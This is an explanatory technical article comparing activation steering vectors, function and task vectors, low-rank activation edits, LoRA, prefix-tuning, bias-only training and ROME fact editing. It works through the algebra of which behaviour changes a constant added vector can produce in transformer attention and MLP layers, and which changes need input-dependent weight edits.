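# Steering vectors and weight changes: which behaviours of a language model an added vector can change, and which need a different computation

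## Steering vectors, function vectors and weight changes: what each one edits

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the model's intermediate calculations while it processes text. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set in training that define those calculations, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. People use both methods for purposes such as changing a model's tone or getting it to perform a particular task, but it isn't obvious that both can do the same things. A steering vector is the same for every input, whereas the effect of a weight change can differ from one input to the next, and some behaviours may need that variation.

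Suppose someone wants a model to answer every question in formal language, translate each English word it receives into French, or swap upper and lower case, so that "Paris" becomes "pARIS". Could adding one fixed vector produce any of these behaviours without an instruction in the prompt? If not, what kind of edit could? The answer depends on what the rest of the model does with the vector, so this section begins with the architecture.

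### The transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Each block has two layers, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each layer adds its output to the vector at a token position rather than replacing it. This running vector is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h is the state of the stream when it enters a block, then, in the simplified form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the block computes

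h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The "h +" and "h′ +" are the skip connections. Because of them, whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. At any depth, the stream is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A vector that a researcher adds enters this sum in the same way as a layer's own output.

Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at this position and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights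 and multiplies the average by an output matrix. In a translation prompt, the last position can get information about the word to translate this way.

The MLP works on each position separately. In its standard form it is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed vectors known as biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors. Each detector, or neuron, responds to one direction in the incoming vector, and the MLP adds that neuron's own output direction to the stream in proportion to the response. Thanks to the nonlinearity, a neuron can be active on one input and silent on another.

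The formulas above leave out normalisation. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, modern models rescale the stream before each layer. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and bias. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both change only the copy that goes into the layer, not the stream itself. Researchers often drop this step because, for a fixed input, it amounts to a linear map with one rescaling factor. Editing activations needs more care, because the model computes that factor from the edited stream, so it depends on both the added vector and the original input.

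After the last block, the model multiplies the final state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Vectors built from prompts

Steering replaces the state h at a chosen layer with

h + m·v

where v is the steering vector and m is the steering strength, a single number. A negative m pushes the other way. The same v goes in for every input.

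The commonest way to find v is to compare activations on contrasting prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) does this with a single pair, for instance a prompt about love and a prompt about hate, and subtracts one activation from the other. A single pair brings in a good deal of noise, since two prompts differ in more ways than the one that matters. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over hundreds of pairs. They take a multiple-choice question and append either the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour or the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They record the residual stream at the position of that letter and compute

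v = average over all questions of [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a is the activation at the chosen layer. Since the question is the same on both sides, most of what is specific to it cancels. To steer towards formality one would pair each question with a formal and an informal answer. The construction still needs some care: activations at the answer position always differ between the letters "A" and "B", so if the formal answer were always "A", the vector would partly mean "A rather than B".

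The alternative is to train v by gradient descent. The developer freezes all the weights and adjusts only the coordinates of v, step by step, until the steered model gives the desired responses a higher probability. The resulting edit has the same formula.

A function vector is aimed at a task instead of a trait. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite. They run many such prompts for a task and record the average output of every attention head at the last token. To find the heads that matter, they run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and put the recorded average back in for one head at a time. A head scores well if this raises the probability of the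 correct answer. They average the scores over all tasks, keep the best heads (ten out of 448 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters), and add up what those heads put out on average for the task at hand:

vₜ = sum over the selected heads of their mean output on task t

They then add vₜ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contains no examples. The selected heads are the same for every task, but their mean outputs differ between tasks.

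Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use a whole hidden state. They run the model on a prompt like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" up to some intermediate layer and save the state at the last arrow as θ. "Plum" is a dummy query, used so that θ doesn't depend on the word they actually want to ask about. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the state at the arrow with θ. This replaces the state instead of adding a fixed vector to it. The new state is the same for every query, but the change, θ − h, depends on the original state h. The replacement erases whatever the model had already computed about "Corn" at the arrow, so later layers have to retrieve it again, by attention, from the position of the word itself.

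The name "task vector" is a standing source of confusion. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they took it over from work on weights. There, as in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), it means the weights of a model after fine-tuning minus its weights before:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, not a hidden state. Adding τ to the original weights gives back the fine-tuned model, and adding λτ for some number λ gives a weaker or stronger version. One can also subtract τ or add together the τ's of several tasks. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) still defines "task vector" as this difference in weights, but in what follows, "task vector" means the hidden state and "weight-difference vector" means τ. Although τ is a fixed list of numbers, its effect varies with the input because those numbers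 are entries of matrices that multiply the activations.

### Edits whose effect depends on the input

A low-rank activation edit also acts on the residual stream, but what it adds depends on what is already there. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, introduces the family. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives two versions, which in slightly altered notation are

DiReFT: h becomes h + V(Rᵀh + c)

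LoReFT: h becomes h + U(Rᵀh + c − Uᵀh)

R, U and V are each a set of r directions, and c is a list of r numbers. Here r is far smaller than the number of entries in h, and four is a common choice. Rᵀh measures the activation along the directions in R, and DiReFT adds a combination of the directions in V based on those measurements. In LoReFT, the directions in U are perpendicular and have length one. Subtracting Uᵀh removes the activation's old coordinates along them, so the edit replaces these coordinates with Rᵀh + c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training sets R, U, V and c while the model's own weights stay frozen.

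A steering vector is a special case of both DiReFT and LoReFT. When R is zero, DiReFT adds the fixed vector Vc. When R equals U, the two terms containing h in LoReFT cancel, which leaves the fixed vector Uc. The extra parameters in both methods let the edit depend on h.

Weight edits have the same structure. Let W be a weight matrix and x the vector it multiplies. A rank-one weight edit chooses an output direction p and an input direction q and changes W to W + pqᵀ. The layer's output then changes by

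p(q·x)

The change always lies along p, and its size depends on how strongly x points along q. When x is perpendicular to q, the change is zero. Researchers have used such edits to rewrite single facts that a model recalls.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps W frozen and trains an added matrix BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. BA is a sum of r rank-one edits and changes the output by BAx. Full fine-tuning trains every matrix and bias in the model without restricting the rank of the changes. At one linear layer, it directly changes the output by ΔW·x + Δb, where ΔW and Δb are the changes in the layer's weights and bias. It also changes the output indirectly, because changes to earlier layers alter the input x.

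The edits also differ in how many adjustable numbers they have. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a steering vector has 4,096, a rank-8 LoRA has 65,536, and the full matrix with its bias has about 16.8 million.

### A steering vector is a change of bias

Suppose a researcher adds m·v to the stream just after an MLP, at every token. The MLP's last step was to add its bias b₂, also at every token. Adding b₂ and then m·v is the same as adding b₂ + m·v, so one could have changed the bias and obtained an identical model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the point generally. Many of the intermediate vectors in a transformer are outputs of a linear step Wx + b, and steering turns this into

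Wx + (b + m·v)

Ferrando and colleagues note that many recent models, including the Llama family, have no bias terms. In these models a steering vector adds a new bias instead of changing an existing one, but the argument still holds. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only after the end of the user's prompt, and Todd and colleagues add theirs at the last token. These vectors act like a bias that is switched on at some positions and off at others, but they still don't vary with what the text says.

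Fine-tuning can therefore do anything that steering at every token can do, provided it may train that bias or add one, but the reverse doesn't follow. The distinction between editing activations and editing weights is therefore less fundamental than it looks. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a separate category because it leaves the parameters alone, and places ReFT in that category. This grouping is sensible for someone running a model, since an edit to the activations is easy to switch off, but it is less helpful for working out which behaviours an edit can produce. For that purpose, ReFT belongs with LoRA, because both add something that depends on the input, as the shifts in the following table show.

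| Edit | Acts on | Shift it adds | Same for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | activations | m·v | yes |
| Function vector | activations, last token | vₜ | yes |
| Task vector | activations, last token | θ − h | no, though the resulting state is |
| Low-rank activation edit (DiReFT) | activations | V(Rᵀh + c) | no |
| Rank-one weight edit | one weight matrix | p(q·x) | no |
| LoRA | chosen weight matrices | BAx | no |
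| Full fine-tuning | all weights and biases | ΔW·x + Δb, plus the effect of changed inputs | no |

A "no" in the last column can be a matter of degree. If q·x is nearly the same number on all the text a model processes, a rank-one edit adds nearly the same vector each time, so in practice it is a steering vector. More generally, the shift produced by any edit is the sum of its average over a set of inputs and a remainder that varies from input to input. A steering vector could supply the average.

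### What counts as transforming the computation

An edit transforms a layer's computation if adding a constant vector to the layer's output could not produce the same change. That is, if the layer computed f(x) from input x before the edit and g(x) after it, then g(x) − f(x) varies with x.

The case-swapping request needs an edit that depends on the input, though not a large one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model marks the case of a letter along one direction u of length one, with +1 for upper case and −1 for lower. Swapping means subtracting 2u from every capital and adding 2u to every small letter. No constant vector does both, and one that turns small letters into capitals pushes the capitals further in the direction they already point. The rule "h becomes h − 2u(u·h)" swaps every letter, and it is a low-rank activation edit with a single direction. Building the same correction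 into the next weight matrix takes only a rank-one edit.

Translation raises a similar difficulty, since changing "dog" to "chien" requires a different step from changing "cat" to "chat". Formality looks easier, because adding the same vector could conceivably make every answer more formal.

The definition concerns only one layer, and the layers after it are nonlinear, so none of this determines what a constant vector can make the whole model do. If a model has already learned to translate, its later layers contain the input-dependent steps that turn English words into French ones, and an added vector might only have to activate them. This would be elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. The same could be true of swapping case, if some later layer can already do it and responds to a direction that the vector can supply.

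## What a constant vector does inside attention and MLP layers

Steering adds the same vector to the residual stream for every input, but later layers respond to it differently on different inputs. What a single vector can achieve depends on how much those responses can vary. We write v for the vector multiplied by its steering strength, so steering replaces an activation x with x + v.

A linear map passes on a constant shift as another constant shift:

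W(x + v) = Wx + Wv

The output changes by Wv whatever x is. The skip connections also carry v itself forward unchanged. If nothing else happened to v, it would add a fixed amount to each word's score, the same on every input (ignoring normalisation for now). Raising the scores of formal words would make answers somewhat more formal. Raising every French word's score by the same amount could even make the model answer "dog" with "chien", but only if "chien" already scored higher than every other French word at that point.

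### Neurons in the MLP

A neuron with input weights w and bias b computes a pre-activation a = w·x + b from its input x, and ReLU sets a to zero if it is negative. Adding a steering vector v to x changes a to a + w·v. Since w·v is the same for every input, this amounts to moving the neuron's threshold.

Moving a threshold changes some outputs more than others. Suppose w·v = 2. If the pre-activation is 1, the output rises by 2, from 1 to 3. If it is −1, the output rises by only 1, from 0 to 1, because half of the shift is used to bring the pre-activation up to zero. If it is −5, the output is 0 before and after. If w·v were negative enough, the neuron would output 0 on every input, and if it were positive enough, the neuron would be active on every input.

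A constant vector therefore transforms the computation of an MLP that receives it, in the sense defined earlier, because the change in the layer's output varies with x. The effect is stronger in Llama and many other recent models, where the change depends on x even if no neuron switches on or off. For each neuron, their MLPs multiply two values computed from x, and v shifts both.

With the right neurons in place, this is enough to swap upper and lower case. Take the earlier illustration, in which u·h is +1 for a capital and −1 for a small letter. Let g be another direction of length one, perpendicular to u, along which ordinary text has no component. Now suppose some MLP contains these two neurons:

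ReLU(u·h + g·h − 10), which adds −2u to the stream in proportion to its output

ReLU(−u·h + g·h − 10), which adds +2u in proportion to its output

On ordinary text both neurons output zero, because the magnitude of u·h stays well below 10. Adding v = 10g cancels the −10 in each and leaves ReLU(u·h) and ReLU(−u·h). A capital letter then activates only the neuron that subtracts 2u, and a lowercase letter activates only the one that adds 2u. The same vector swaps the case of every letter because the weights already contained the input-dependent computation, and v activated it.

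### Attention scores

Attention compares pairs of positions. Let xᵢ be the vector at the position that is gathering information (the query) and xⱼ the vector at a position it can gather from (the key). Write M for the product of the head's query and key matrices, with the division by the square root of the head's dimension included, so that the score is xᵢᵀMxⱼ. With v added at every position, the score becomes

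(xᵢ + v)ᵀM(xⱼ + v) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ + xᵢᵀMv + vᵀMxⱼ + vᵀMv

The softmax raises e to the power of each score for query i and divides by the total, so adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by eᶜ and changes nothing. Neither xᵢᵀMv nor vᵀMv contains xⱼ. They are the same for every key that query i can see, and they cancel. Two terms remain:

xᵢᵀMxⱼ + vᵀMxⱼ

The new term, vᵀMxⱼ, is a bonus or penalty for key j that depends on what is at position j but not on the query. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) gives the same expansion for the bias terms that many transformers have in their query and key maps, and Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that removing the key bias doesn't change the layer's output. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the bonus multiplies the key's weight before normalization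 by the same factor for every query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026), which adds such a bonus on purpose, describes it as a positive gate on each token. A steering vector could, for instance, double the weight of every name relative to other tokens for all queries, but it couldn't double it for some queries and halve it for others.

The vector also enters the values that the head averages. Since the attention weights sum to one, the average moves by exactly W_V v, where W_V is the value matrix, so this part of the effect is also constant. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) proves both results together for constants added separately to queries, keys and values. The constant in the keys drops out, the one in the values passes straight into the head's output, and the one in the queries reweights the keys. A vector added to the residual stream can't shift queries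 and values independently, because both shifts come from the same v. *DISCO* instead steers them with separate vectors, and this method beat the other steering methods tested in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

How much of a vector's steering effect comes from changing the attention weights depends on where the vector is added. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) add vectors only to the queries, so within that layer a vector can only change the attention weights. When they removed the parts of the vector that lay along the main directions in which keys differ, most of the steering effect disappeared, even when those directions covered only 20% of the variance. By contrast, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a case study of refusal, reports that freezing the attention weights at their unsteered levels mattered little for its vector,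 whereas blocking the vector's effect on the value vectors or its direct effect on the MLPs mattered a great deal.

### Two queries that should swap

A shared bonus can't make two queries swap the tokens they mainly attend to. Suppose two positions can both attend to the same two earlier tokens, A and B. Query 1 gives them scores of 2 and 0, and query 2 gives them 0 and 2. After the softmax, query 1 puts 88% of its attention on A, and query 2 puts 88% on B. Now suppose the new task requires the reverse, with query 1 attending mainly to B and query 2 mainly to A.

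Steering can add some number a to A's score and some number b to B's, the same for both queries. The scores become

query 1: (2 + a, b), which favours B only if b − a is greater than 2

query 2: (a, 2 + b), which favours A only if b − a is less than −2

No pair of numbers meets both conditions. Increasing the steering strength doesn't help, because with b − a = 4 both queries attend to B.

A rank-one change to M can swap the scores, which no constant bonus can do. Let query 1 and token A both have the vector (1, 0), and query 2 and token B both have the vector (0, 1). The original scores come from a matrix M with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the swapped scores come from a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). The second matrix minus the first has rows (−2, 2) and (2, −2). This difference is −2 times the column (1, −1) multiplied by the row (1, −1), so it has rank one.

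### Where the cancellation breaks down

The argument depends on the same v reaching every query and key, and on the score being just xᵢᵀMxⱼ. Real models depart from these assumptions in several ways.

Some methods, such as function vectors, steer only part of the text. The term xᵢᵀMv then appears only in the scores of steered keys, so the amount of attention that shifts between the steered and unsteered parts can depend on the query. For two unsteered keys, such as A and B above, the only new term that affects their relative attention is still vᵀMxⱼ.

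Normalisation rescales each vector before the attention head uses it. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the scaling factors at the two positions after steering, the term that would otherwise cancel becomes rᵢrⱼxᵢᵀMv. This term varies between keys whenever rⱼ does, and it contains the query, so in principle it could help with a swap. It nearly cancels when all the keys have about the same length. Torop and colleagues avoid the problem by adding their vectors after normalisation. A very long v also shrinks the original activation's share of the normalised vector, which is one way strong steering can do damage.

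Rotary position encoding, which the Llama models use, rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with their position. M then depends on the distance between the query and the key, so xᵢᵀMv differs between near and distant keys. This difference could produce the swap for one particular arrangement of A and B. But it doesn't depend on the key's content, so if A and B changed places, this part of the preference would still favour the same position, whichever token was there. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their algebra and write that minor modifications would extend the algebra to cover it.

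The most important departure comes from earlier layers. By the time a head several blocks later reads the stream, MLPs have responded to v differently at different positions, and so have other attention heads. The head receives a shift δᵢ at position i and a different shift δⱼ at position j. The score then contains

xᵢᵀMδⱼ

which depends on the content of both query and key and doesn't cancel. Now the swap is possible again. If v switched on neurons in an earlier MLP that exchanged the vectors of A and B and left the two queries alone, query 1 would attend to B and query 2 to A, with M unchanged. Luo and colleagues restrict their analysis to query steering for a related reason: a vector in the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. The impossibility result is therefore about one head that reads v directly, and a deep model can get around it if its earlier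 layers already contain suitable neurons.

### Prefix-tuning can select a skill but struggles to add one

A close relative of steering has the same restriction in a slightly different form. In prefix-tuning, a developer trains a few vectors and places them ahead of the text at every layer, as if they were the activations of extra tokens, while the model's weights stay frozen. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what this does to an attention head. With a single prefix vector s, query i gives some share αᵢ of its attention to the prefix, and its attention to everything else shrinks by the factor 1 − αᵢ. If tᵢ was the head's output before, the new output is

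αᵢW_V s + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ

A prefix doesn't change the ratios between the attention weights on the actual text, so within its own layer it can't create the shared preference for certain keys that a steering vector can. But αᵢ depends on the query, so the size of the shift towards W_V s varies with the input, whereas a steering vector shifts the values by the same W_V v everywhere. Longer prefixes allow more directions, one per prefix vector. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the distribution of attention over the prefix hardly changed from input to input, so the extra directions went largely unused.

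In the same paper's sorting experiments, a small transformer with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix achieved 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it attend to the largest first. Another one-layer model, with four heads, was trained on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model was right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The prefix now worked for descending order too, because this model already had a head that could sort that way.

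With a prefix of twelve vectors, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort digits in ascending order and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% accuracy when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs. In a four-layer model, a rank-one LoRA on the MLPs reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%. This is good evidence that the form of the edit matters as well as the number of trainable parameters, but the models are tiny, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the result carries over to large ones.

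Their account of deeper layers is less precise. They follow the prefix's effect into a second attention layer, with MLPs, skip connections and normalisation removed, and get a four-term expansion like the one above. They label each of the two mixed terms as dependent on one position only, but these terms also carry the factors αᵢ and αⱼ. If αⱼ differs between keys, the term that contains the query doesn't cancel, so some dependence on both positions remains. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the one-layer result and adds that prefixes at lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones. This also explains how *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) could find that prefixes alter the attention patterns of real language models considerably, and more so as they get longer. That paper concludes that rigid attention isn't why prefix-tuning performs badly,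 which is a fair challenge to that explanation of the poor performance but leaves the algebra intact. The abstract of *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?* in Oxford's research archive calls prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, while the conference paper has "potentially less expressive".

### Training only the biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) prove an apparently opposite result in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*. They take a network with one hidden layer and random, fixed weights, and train only the biases of the hidden neurons. If the network is wide enough, it can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy, with probability arbitrarily close to one. Changing these biases moves the neurons' thresholds, which is what a steering vector does in an MLP.

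The proof uses biases to select neurons from a random network. A classical theorem guarantees that some ordinary network of width n, with all its weights trained, approximates the desired function. A vastly wider random network will almost certainly contain n neurons whose weights and biases are very close to those of the trained network. If the biases of all the other neurons are set so low that they never activate, only the n matching neurons contribute to the output, and they approximate the desired function.

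The two results are consistent. Petrov and colleagues start from a given model and ask what a prefix can make one of its attention layers do, whereas Williams and colleagues start from a function and can choose the network's width to suit it. In both cases the frozen weights must already contain the computation. Petrov and colleagues had trained the four-head sorter to sort in descending order, and the random network contains the desired function because it is large enough to contain nearly every function of a certain size. The theorem about biases also concerns networks like an MLP, which can process whatever attention brings to a position but cannot access a token that attention left out.

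Williams and colleagues calculate that their bound requires a width of at least 8.34 trillion neurons to reproduce a target network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output, if each parameter must match within 0.05 and the construction may fail one time in ten. They say the bound is very weak, and their experiments used far fewer neurons. Using a single set of random weights and 32,000 hidden neurons, they trained separate biases for seven image-classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or items of clothing. On six of the seven tasks, accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size, even though they trained only 32,000 biases per task instead of about 25 million parameters. Neurons with higher biases also tended to vary more in their activity on a task, as one would expect if low biases were switching neurons off.

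Williams and colleagues set every hidden bias independently, whereas a steering vector v added to the residual stream shifts all of an MLP's hidden biases together, by W₁v. In GPT-J, v has 4,096 coordinates and each MLP has 16,384 neurons, so v cannot produce most combinations of bias changes. If two neurons have exactly opposite input weights, for example, any v that raises one neuron's bias lowers the other's by the same amount. Adding a vector with 16,384 coordinates inside the MLP, just before the nonlinearity, would avoid this limit. Xu and colleagues include that linear output in their framework, but changing it is a different and larger edit than the usual one of adding a vector to the residual stream.

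Similar theorems exist for prompts, with similar drawbacks. Petrov and colleagues mention their later work, in which a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function from sequences to sequences if its frozen weights are of the right kind. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for this, though the depth grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, instead use a single attention layer with random weights, which reads a long prompt of vectors followed by one query token. They calculate the prompt vectors by solving systems of linear equations, without any training. Each prompt vector stores the function's value at one point, and attention averages the values stored for points near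 the query. Because there is only one text token, the fixed ratios between text tokens don't limit this construction. But for inputs that vary in ten independent ways, their error rate implies that each tenfold reduction in error requires a prompt about a million times longer, even for the smoothest functions they cover.

None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the right biases or the right vector, least of all from a few hundred examples. Williams and colleagues found this problem in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each step. When they trained only the biases, a network could learn to produce a standard oscillation only if its random recurrent weights were large enough, whereas fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters weren't sensitive to the initial size of those weights. Both approaches succeeded on a simulated reaching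 task, but training the biases took about 10,000 passes through the targets, compared with about 1,000 for full training.

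## Weight edits as shifts that depend on the input

A rank-one weight edit, like the one that made the attention swap possible, shifts a matrix's output by p(q·x). This amounts to adding a steering vector p whose strength, q·x, depends on the input x. The factor q·x acts like a gate on p, except that it can be negative or greater than one.

Take q = (1, 0) and three inputs of length one:

| Input x | Gate q·x | Shift from the rank-one edit | Shift from a steering vector p |
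|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | p | p |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | p |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6p | p |

Changing the steering strength rescales the last column, but its three entries remain equal.

A LoRA adds the shift BAx, in which each row of A acts as a gate q and the matching column of B as its p. A rank-8 LoRA therefore adds a mixture of eight vectors in proportions that depend on the input. In a rank-one edit, the input changes only how far the shift goes along p, but in a LoRA of rank two or more it can also change the shift's direction.

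### How much of an edit is constant

As noted earlier, the shift s(x) that an edit produces is its average s̄ over some set of inputs plus a remainder that varies. For a weight change ΔW, the average is ΔW·x̄, the effect of the edit on the mean input x̄. Since the remainder averages to zero, the squared lengths add up:

average of |s(x)|² = |s̄|² + average of |s(x) − s̄|²

The constant share is |s̄|² divided by the left-hand side. It is the fraction of the mean squared shift that a steering vector could supply. The steering vector that comes closest to the edit is s̄.

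In the example, the gate averages (1 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.533 and its square averages (1 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.453. The constant share is 0.533²/0.453, or about 63%. The best steering vector is 0.533p, which gives the first input about half the shift it should get and the second a shift it shouldn't get.

The constant share depends on the inputs as well as the edit. If a gate is 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean and its mean square are both 0.001, so the constant share is 0.1%. Multiplying the whole edit by a strength m, as Xu and colleagues do with both LoRAs and steering vectors, doesn't change the share. Even when the constant share is 95%, the remaining 5% of the squared shift could change which of two answers the model gives if later layers are sensitive to that part.

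Activations also needn't be centred on zero. Suppose we add (3, 0) to each of the three inputs, which gives (4, 0), (3, 1) and (3.6, 0.8). The gates are now 4, 3 and 3.6. They differ from each other as much as before, but their average is 3.53 and the constant share is almost 99%. A LoRA whose gates respond strongly to a large mean activation can therefore act almost like a constant vector, and some fine-tunes do. But if q is perpendicular to the mean, the constant share is zero.

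### Editing one fact with ROME

Changing a single fact requires a gate that stays close to zero on nearly all text. For example, we might want a model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places any other landmark. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an edit with such a gate, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

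To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6. ROME therefore edits the second matrix of a middle MLP, which was W₂ in the earlier formula and is W here. Its input is the vector of neuron activations. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key it receives (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). The edit takes three steps.

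1. **Find the key.** They run the model on the subject's name preceded by 50 short random texts, record the neuron activations at the name's last token and average them. The result, k\*, is roughly what the matrix receives whenever the model has just processed "Space Needle".

2. **Find the value.** Gradient descent finds an MLP output, v\*, that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the usual output at that token. The loss also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model's general description of the subject stays the same. No weights have changed yet.

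3. **Write the pair into the weights.** W becomes W + (v\* − Wk\*)qᵀ, where

q = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over keys k from a sample of Wikipedia text. In the notation above, p is v\* − Wk\*, a steering vector trained for one fact, and q is its gate. Since q·k\* = 1, the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\*.

Many other gates equal 1 on k\*. ROME's formula gives the one with the smallest mean square on the Wikipedia keys, to disturb the layer's other outputs as little as possible. For example, suppose keys have two coordinates, uncorrelated in ordinary text, with mean squares of 9 and 1, and let k\* = (1, 1). The obvious gate, (0.5, 0.5), has a mean square of 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. ROME's gate, (0.1, 0.9), puts most of its weight on the coordinate that is usually small, so its mean square is 0.01 × 9 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.9. Because C isn't centred, the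 formula also penalises a response to the mean key, the response that made the LoRA above nearly constant.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts, making one edit at a time. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, and generalisation is the same measure on paraphrases. Locality, which they call specificity, is how often the old answer stays ahead for similar subjects of which it is true, such as other places in Seattle. These are their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

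| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning a layer also produces a shift that depends on the input, but here it changed the answer for many neighbouring subjects too. The problem was worse in GPT-J, where fine-tuning scored 10.3 for locality and ROME scored 78.9. An edit to one fact therefore needs to affect only inputs that involve that fact, but ordinary training on a single sentence doesn't penalise a shift that affects other inputs.

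In these results, an edit counts as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. Human judges found text from ROME more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. A successful edit at a layer also doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports that later work found this kind of tracing to be a poor predictor of where an edit will succeed.

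### Why a vector without a gate changes other facts

If we skipped the third step and added v\* − Wk\* at the last token of every subject, every landmark would get the same push towards Paris. If Paris needs 5 more points to overtake Seattle for the Space Needle, a vector that adds those points directly will also switch the answer to Paris for every landmark whose true city leads Paris by less than 5.

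Later layers could in principle confine the vector's effect to the Space Needle, just as the two neurons in the case-swapping example responded differently to capitals and small letters. But they would need neurons that already respond to this vector and this subject together, and training on ordinary text is unlikely to have produced such neurons for a false fact.

ROME's gate isn't perfectly selective either. The key comes from the subject's last token, which the model often processes before the rest of the question. The gate then opens equally for "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in", so only a careful choice of v\* can keep the second answer unchanged. Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits to facts about well-known entities. ROME scored 27% in GPT-2 XL and 53% in Llama 2 7B on preserving the subject's other facts, though most of the other methods did little better.

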